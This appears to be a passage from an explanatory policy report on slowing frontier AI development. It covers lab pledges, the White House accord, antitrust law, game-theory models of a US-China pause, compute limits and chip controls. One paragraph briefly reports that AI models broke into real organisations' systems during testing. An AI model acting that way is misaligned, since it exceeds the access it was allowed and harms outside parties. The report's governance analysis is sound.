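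OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that pacing was needed and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction but said the details needed work. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Altman and Musk did not endorse the full plan. Nobody named a specific limit on the pace of development that their company would accept.

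On 29 September Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to have internal safety controls, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and does not limit the speed of AI development. In Gan's model, it would change the race only if it led labs to do more safety work. If every lab in the model raised the share of computing power it spent on safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. It would not fall further because the labs would respond by putting all their remaining computing power into capability research.

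On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that it will wait longer if its safety and security work isn't ready by then. The company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and similar work and is moving more than 100 others. It is also trying out a rule that it must wait 14 days after a new frontier model finishes training before using it to help make later models more capable.

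### Did other labs follow?

OpenAI's promise to admit evaluators is the clearest case of one lab copying another. Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calls such imitation a "race to the top" and says it often works through recruitment. New employees tell the companies they turned down that a particular safety practice drew them to Anthropic, and those companies become more interested in it. But admitting evaluators hurts a lab much less than falling behind. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic has to stay near the front of the race to have this influence, and that doing so encourages its rivals to go faster too.

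No lab is known to have slowed its development because another did. OpenAI's pauses followed its own incidents and test results. Amodei described Anthropic's November delay as a precaution and said no security incident had prompted it, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. After OpenAI disclosed the accidental July attack, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test transcripts and eventually found four cases in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. The search was a response to new evidence of danger, and it would have made sense whether or not OpenAI had slowed down.

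It is also unclear whether anyone took advantage of the pauses. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on Amodei's plan. But labs start work on a model long before they release it, so these dates can't show that Google sped up in response. Anthropic also released new models during the autumn. Outsiders would need internal information from the labs to tell whether any of them had changed pace.

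Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. In Gan's model, if three labs were evenly matched, such a delay would reduce one lab's chance of winning the prize only from 33% to about 31%. Tech Trenches doubts that the delay hurt Anthropic much, and objects that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or can check when training starts. But it also reports that Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock-market listing. A false statement in the prospectus could bring legal penalties, so the delay was probably real. Anthropic still decides how long it lasts.

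A lab could avoid falling behind by promising to slow down only if its rivals did, much as a state can under a treaty's participation clause. Tech Trenches says Anthropic had earlier made a pledge that applied only if every rival did the same, and dismisses it because one rival never would. A pledge that depended on only the two or three leading labs would be easier to trigger, but the labs' lawyers might advise against discussing it.

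### The antitrust obstacle

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements automatically, including price-fixing and pure limits on output. They judge others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits against the harm to competition. Holland & Knight warn that a court could treat a promise to slow AI development as a limit on output, in which case its safety purpose would probably not make it legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the engineers argued that low bids would endanger the public.

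A pacing agreement among AI labs resembles a cartel in that each member is tempted to break it. Antitrust law protects customers by keeping that temptation strong, but a pacing agreement would have to overcome it to work.

Without much legal risk, a lab can admit evaluators or delay a model on its own, and labs can do safety research together while setting their own development schedules. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act directs courts to judge joint research and the setting of technical standards by the rule of reason, but it only partially protects pacing agreements. Gan notes that even the regular meetings on safety standards planned under the White House accord may raise antitrust concerns.

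Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026) reports that Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver that would let competing labs discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Government officials could also mediate the talks. According to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*, lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies wondered whether a waiver would strengthen the largest firms. Even if federal officials promised not to prosecute, customers and state governments could still sue, so reliable protection would probably require an act of Congress.

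Congress could also regulate the pace directly, so that the labs would not need an agreement. American labs are better placed than states here because they have an authority above them that can bind them all. In November Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a lab could use a much more capable model to improve the next generation. Regulators could also block training or deployment if a model's safeguards did not match its capabilities. Such a law would be closer to Gan's common rule than any voluntary pledge, although it would not bind foreign labs.

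These were still proposals in December 2026. President Trump had dismissed fears about AI as a "hoax" within days of Amodei's first essay, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. The same article argues that a speed limit on self-improvement would be hard to verify, because a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks from outside like one where it is answering ordinary questions. Evaluators inside the building could tell the difference if the lab gave them enough access.

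### Would a slower race protect the leaders?

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that pacing rules would benefit Anthropic and other established labs because newcomers could not afford to comply. It also questions how independent the evaluators would be. METR, the research group that investigated the Hugging Face attack, says it takes no money from AI companies, but one of its funders was co-founded by Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, for $1 billion over five years.

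The New Indian Express links the criticism to an older argument by the economist George Stigler that industries generally acquire the regulation that governs them and use it for their own benefit. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI start-up Argil, likewise objected that the incumbents would write the rules and that Amodei had said nothing about how to control the officials who enforced them. Tech Trenches points out that the November essay appeared eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading.

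Amodei's proposals would cover only companies whose models are at or near the frontier, so a start-up with a weaker model would have no new duties. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by their negligence even when they follow the rules, and states to be free to set stricter rules. A company that only wanted protection from competition would have little reason to ask for either. But the exemption for weaker models only partly answers the critics, because a newcomer would face the full cost of compliance just as it became a serious competitor.

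Who benefits also depends on the kind of limit. Suppose one lab is six months ahead of another. If a rule halves both labs' speed, the follower needs a year to reach the leader's present level, and the leader stays ahead. If the rule instead stops any lab at a given capability until its safeguards are adequate, the leader has to wait while the follower catches up, as happens when Fudenberg and Koh's firms pace. Amodei's plan includes a waiting period, which would tend to preserve existing leads, and a power to block inadequately protected models, which could shrink those leads.

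A rule can also protect the public even if the companies that support it expect to profit. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, backed international limits in 1986, and many observers thought it expected to profit from selling substitutes. The Montreal Protocol still succeeded. But governments could check how much of each chemical a company produced without relying on the company's own account. They would need similar access to AI labs to know whether a pacing rule was slowing any of them down.

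## A US-China agreement on AI and the parties outside it

An American law limiting the pace of AI development would not bind Chinese labs, and Congress might not pass one if it expected China to use the time to catch up. Most companies near the frontier are in these two countries, so proposals for an international limit usually start with an agreement between their governments.

American models are only about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, according to an estimate cited by Finke (2026) in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. Such estimates compare released models, so they miss any that the labs haven't released. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* puts the United States ahead in capital and computing power, and China ahead in open-source models, electricity generation and the use of AI in industry and government.

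### When pausing would serve both countries

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues model two states that could build superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost all economically useful work. Each state chooses to race or to pause for safety. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, which harms both states.

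The outcome depends mainly on the gap between the two states, how much more the winner gets than the loser, and how much harm losing control would do. The table applies the paper's formulas to a winner-take-all contest. It measures the harm from losing control in multiples of the value of a safe win.

| Leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Both race | Either both race or both pause | Leader pauses, follower races | Both pause |
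|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | – | above 8.9 |
| 75% | below 2.9 | 2.9 to 3.9 | – | above 3.9 |
| 90% | below 1.0 | – | 1.0 to 3.7 | above 3.7 |

Roussel and colleagues call the four situations Preemption, Trust, Subversion and Safe Harmony, in the order of the columns. Trust is a stag hunt. Suppose two evenly matched states think losing control would be five times as bad as a safe win is good. If its rival pauses, a state gets 0.50 by pausing and 0.08 by racing, so it pauses too. If its rival races, it gets −0.43 by pausing and −0.33 by racing, so it races. Subversion occurs when the leader is far enough ahead to be careful, while the follower sees racing as its only chance.

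Restraint is easier when winning brings less of an advantage over losing. If the loser still got half as much as the winner, two evenly matched states could sustain a pause at a cost of 0.3 instead of 1.6.

Pausing is less of a sacrifice in this model than it would be in reality, because if both states pause, one of them still wins, and wins safely. The model therefore describes a careful race better than a ban that might last for decades, during which neither country would get superintelligence.

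### Is the race a stag hunt?

*The Manhattan Trap*, a 2025 paper by Katzke and Futerman cited by Roussel and colleagues, argues that the race to superintelligence is a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt. It argues that racing makes great-power war and loss of control so much more likely that mutual restraint is the only sound strategy. If that is right, the United States and China mainly need assurance about each other's intentions.

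To show that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, a critic would have to argue that the United States should keep racing even if it were certain that China had stopped. The common reply that China would gain an enormous advantage if the United States stopped alone doesn't show this, because that would also be true in a stag hunt.

Some governments might well think so. In the evenly matched case, a government that puts the cost of losing control at 1 will race whatever its rival does. The rival will then race too, unless it puts the cost above 8.9. The race is a stag hunt only if both governments take the danger seriously enough and agree that racing is risky. If the chance of losing control were 5% instead of 15%, a pause could hold only if both governments put the cost at 2.9 or more, instead of 1.6.

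Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see the danger. They cite opinion polls, statements by leading researchers, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, and President Biden's executive order on AI safety that year. But none of this is strong evidence of what China's leaders privately believe, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

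### How long an agreement could last

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) assumes that the US-China AI race is a prisoner's dilemma and asks how long inspections could hold an agreement together. Under the agreement, both countries stop improving their AI's capabilities but continue their safety research. The follower starts six months behind but would need 12 months to catch a leader that had halted, because about 80% of the follower's early progress comes from copying the leader, and there is less to copy as the gap closes.

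Suppose the leader is 100 points ahead, and each month the follower gains 3.4 points from its own research plus 13.3% of the remaining gap. At first it gains 16.7 points a month, which would close the gap in six months if that pace held. Once the gap has halved, it gains only 10 points a month, and near the end almost all its gains come from its own research. It catches up after about 12 months.

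If the follower cheats, the leader has those 12 months to respond. That time shrinks during the pause because both countries keep adding computing power. Their computing power doubles every six months, as in Gan's model of competing labs, and this doubles their research capacity every year. A follower that waits a year before cheating therefore needs only 8.6 months to close the same gap.

In Gan's example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1 if both race. A country that breaks out undetected gets 3.2, and its rival gets 0.6. If inspectors discover the breakout in time, the rival restarts its own programme and both get 1. A 32% chance of timely discovery is enough to deter cheating, because the cheat's expected payoff would be 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, which is what it would get by complying.

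Reaching that 32% takes more intensive monitoring as the window shrinks. Neither country will accept monitoring that lowers its payoff by more than 1.5, which is all the agreement adds to it.

| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring, for each country | Gain left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
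| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

The gain runs out at month 18.9, when the window has shrunk to 6.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the countries could keep cooperating through month 31.8 of a planned 36-month pause. After that, the scheduled restart would come before a country that cheated could catch up. If monitoring cost twice as much, they would never sign, because they would need a window of 13.8 months and have only 12.

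Cooperation would last only until month 10.9 if a country needed two months to restart its programme. If both countries also committed to the same safety research, it would last until month 25.5, because cooperating would be safer and cheating less attractive by comparison. A follower six months behind the leader but with equal computing power would catch up in 4.4 months, so no agreement could begin unless monitoring became cheaper.

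Gan chose the payoffs, the cost of monitoring and the growth rate of computing power for illustration. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are the AI Futures Project's judgments. Gan also assumed that the follower always has 12 months to respond to a breakout by the leader. If this window shrinks as well, cooperation could end at month 12.4. The monitoring cost covers only resources, so the model leaves out the problem Coe and Vaynman raise, that inspectors may learn things a rival could exploit.

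He also assumed that overtaking the leader is decisive even if the follower's lead is temporary. In his scenario, a follower that cheated throughout a 36-month pause would overtake the halted leader, but the leader would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If all that mattered was building that AI first, the follower's breakout would not be decisive.

The danger of a race is also uncertain. Gan's underlying scenario puts the chance of catastrophe at 80% if both countries race, twice the 40% in the example. At 80%, the leader would at first rather let the other country cheat than restart the race, so its threat to restart it would not deter cheating. Cooperation would be possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4, once safety research had made a race more survivable. The specific months therefore mean little, but the response window shrinks under all these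 assumptions, which can be hard to notice if the visible lead stays the same. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year joint pause, which would last well beyond all these dates.

### Countries outside the agreement

A third country could undo an agreement even if the United States and China both kept it. A country that stays out of a climate treaty mainly saves money, but one that stays out of an AI halt could eventually take the lead, and it gets closer to doing so the longer the halt lasts.

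In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that a halt must reach every country. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligence built with anything like current methods as a threat to human survival. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years, unless the two countries enforced the pause on everyone else.

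The proposed agreement would limit how much computation a developer may use to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs.

| Computation used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Less than 10²² | Unrestricted |

Some existing models needed more computation than the upper limit allows. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times the limit. The agreement would also forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip released in 2022, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take around five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. A thousand could do it in about a month.

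A low limit provides a wide margin of safety, but many more outsiders could exceed it. By these figures, a country or company with about $30 million to spend on chips could do so. A higher limit would leave fewer potential violators to watch, but would allow members to train models much closer to whatever level is dangerous.

Better training methods would weaken any fixed limit on training computation. Scher and colleagues cite research finding that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. After a little over four years, a run small enough to escape monitoring could produce what now takes 10²⁴ operations. Progress can also come in jumps, as when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about two years' worth of computation. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research on AI methods as well as chips. They think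 inspectors could check this partly by interviewing researchers, because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But an outsider could continue that research, and members could not easily prevent its results from spreading.

Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to attract nearly every other country once governments understand the danger. It could offer members security and access to AI infrastructure, deny chips to countries that refused to join, and if necessary sanction them or disrupt their AI projects. This is plausible if both powers are seriously alarmed. But Scher and colleagues concede that neither was concerned enough in 2025 to halt its own AI development, a much smaller step than forcing other countries to halt theirs.

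Finke thinks all capable states would probably join an AI agreement but, to be cautious, he assumes that only China and the members of NATO do. That would leave out Japan, South Korea, India and the Gulf states, for example. He also assumes that signatories have no technical means of shutting down one another's AI infrastructure, so they comply mainly to protect their reputations.

Under his proposal, the agreement would run for a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for relaxing the limits. A member could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances by giving four months' notice. He imagines an outsider that has just acquired enough chips for a training run at the limit and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest data centre build so far took about four months, so a signatory that gave notice immediately would be free to resume before the outsider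 had finished.

This works only if signatories notice the construction as it begins. A short notice period also makes it easier for a member to prepare secretly and then leave, as a state could under the non-proliferation treaty's three-month rule. The 1936 naval treaty let signatories exceed its limits if an outsider did. A similar clause might serve Finke's purpose better, because one alarming outsider would not have to end restraint between the United States and China.

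### Chips, trade and sabotage

Chips are the coalition's best means of influencing outsiders. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, and a few companies control the supply. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan makes them, and ASML in the Netherlands makes the only machines that can print the most advanced designs. The United States already uses this control to restrict exports. According to GZERO Media, it began requiring licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil on 16 November 2026 because it feared buyers there would pass chips on to China.

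Taiwan and the Netherlands would also have to help enforce the halt. Without China, the controls would have a growing gap, since Chinese companies could eventually sell their own chips to outsiders. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), China is determined to build a domestic supply chain and began trying long before the American restrictions. If the United States and China both belonged to the agreement, they could jointly deny chips to outsiders, much as the Nuclear Suppliers Group restricts nuclear equipment.

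Chips have been less useful as a reward for China. In January 2026 the United States began considering licences for sales of the H200, one of Nvidia's older high-end chips. Esposito and Sergi (2026), in *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*, report that Chinese companies ordered more than two million, but that Beijing indicated it would approve purchases only in exceptional cases. Beijing wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, so it will not give up much for permission to buy American ones.

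Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not accept a pacing agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should use the threat of throttling to encourage a mutual deal. In Gan's example, if throttling reduced China's racing payoff from 1 to 0.5, the agreement's advantage over racing would rise from 1.5 to 2 for China. But China can retaliate. It has restricted exports of critical minerals before, and its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures after the November chip rule, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

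Trade pressure should work better on smaller outsiders. An outsider that lost access to both the American and Chinese markets would have few good alternatives, like a country outside a large climate club. If the United States applied the pressure alone, the outsider could turn to China. In *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, McFaul expects developing countries to ignore American warnings if Chinese firms offer them cheaper AI models.

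A coalition could also threaten to sabotage an outsider's project, for example by a cyberattack on its data centre. Scher and colleagues allow for this by saying that members could escalate to other means of disrupting development. The threat is most credible against a large, visible facility in a country that can't retaliate. Israel destroyed reactors in Iraq and Syria, but no one would lightly attack a data centre in a nuclear-armed state such as India or Russia. A country that expected an attack might hide its chips or spread them among many sites, which would make monitoring harder.

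All these measures work by slowing an outsider down, and open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, can cancel much of the delay. Suppose an outsider is 24 months behind the countries that have halted, and chip controls halve its speed, so that it needs 48 months to catch up. If a developer then publishes a model six months behind the frontier, the outsider can start from there and needs only 12 months. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. An agreement would therefore have to cover publication as well as training, and China, as the leader in open models, would have the most to give up.

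Copying also matters in the contest between the United States and China. In Gan's model, cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter, as chip controls might, lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5. Halving the rate at which the follower copies the leader lengthens the catch-up time to 14.9 months. Better security at American labs might therefore delay China more than tighter export controls would, though Gan did not estimate what either would cost.

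### The case for keeping a lead

Many American officials would rather stay ahead of China than agree to stop together. The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026) describes how President Biden's national security adviser tried to keep the United States several generations ahead in chips and AI, while leaving room to cooperate with China on shared interests. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* recommends narrow talks combined with maximum pressure, arguing that China is unlikely to make robust safety commitments or keep them.

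A joint limit might well constrain the United States more than China. An American lab that broke it would have to hide the fact from journalists, courts and its own staff, hundreds of whom have publicly asked for the means to slow down. A secret Chinese state programme would face far less scrutiny. The Soviet Union hid the scale of its biological weapons programme for 17 years after signing a ban. If China did the same with AI, the United States could lose its lead before it found out that China was breaking the agreement. An authoritarian government with the most powerful AI could then use it to coerce other countries and suppress opposition at home, perhaps permanently.

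A country that leads in AI can also improve safety without a treaty. In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months and works on safety, the chance falls to 29%. A joint pause of the same length lowers it to 27%, so for the first year China's participation makes little difference. Pausing alone requires a lead, but not inspectors or China's consent.

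The argument assumes that the leader will use its lead to slow down, but a government that treats any loss of ground as dangerous may never do so. A seven-month lead also leaves little time to solve a hard research problem. In Gan's scenario, a joint pause could last much longer than a year, and a 36-month pause would lower the chance of catastrophe to 2.3% if both countries complied. These figures also assume that the first country to finish somehow ends the danger from the other's AI. If it can't, even a 24-month joint pause leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe, because the follower eventually finishes its own AI with weaker safety research. The leader then can't make itself safe by staying ahead, and needs its rival to be careful too.

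The argument for keeping a US lead over China is therefore a strong reason to reject a limit that nobody can verify, but a much weaker reason to reject a verified pause, because both countries would stop where they are and the United States would stay ahead. China may refuse a pause for that reason.

### The talks so far

A US-China agreement on AI would have a small precedent. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that a human, not an AI, must control any decision to use nuclear weapons (China Focus, *The Window Before the Workarounds*, 2026).

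Presidents Trump and Xi went further in September 2026 by agreeing to set up a channel for warning each other about AI emergencies. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, had urged the two governments to discuss pacing. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, set narrower aims in a speech on 10 November. He wanted the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and to alert each other to serious incidents, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026).

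Bessent had already met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York, where they agreed in principle to coordinate. A week after the speech, the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) reported that the talks had produced few tangible results. The United States had just tightened its chip controls by restricting Chinese companies' remote use of advanced American chips in other countries. China objected, but the summit went ahead.

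Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that no major military operation should start without human involvement. He added that competition between the two countries would not affect this agreement, and that American labs needed to keep their lead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China's account was more general. The state-run Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and to keep AI under human control.

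By December 2026 neither government had announced inspections or any limit on training or the pace of development. An alert channel could keep one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. Comparing tests might bring their estimates of the danger closer together, which would help if the race is a stag hunt. But neither measure would reveal a secret training run. The pledge on military decisions would be just as hard to check, because a weapon that requires a person's approval can look exactly like one that doesn't.
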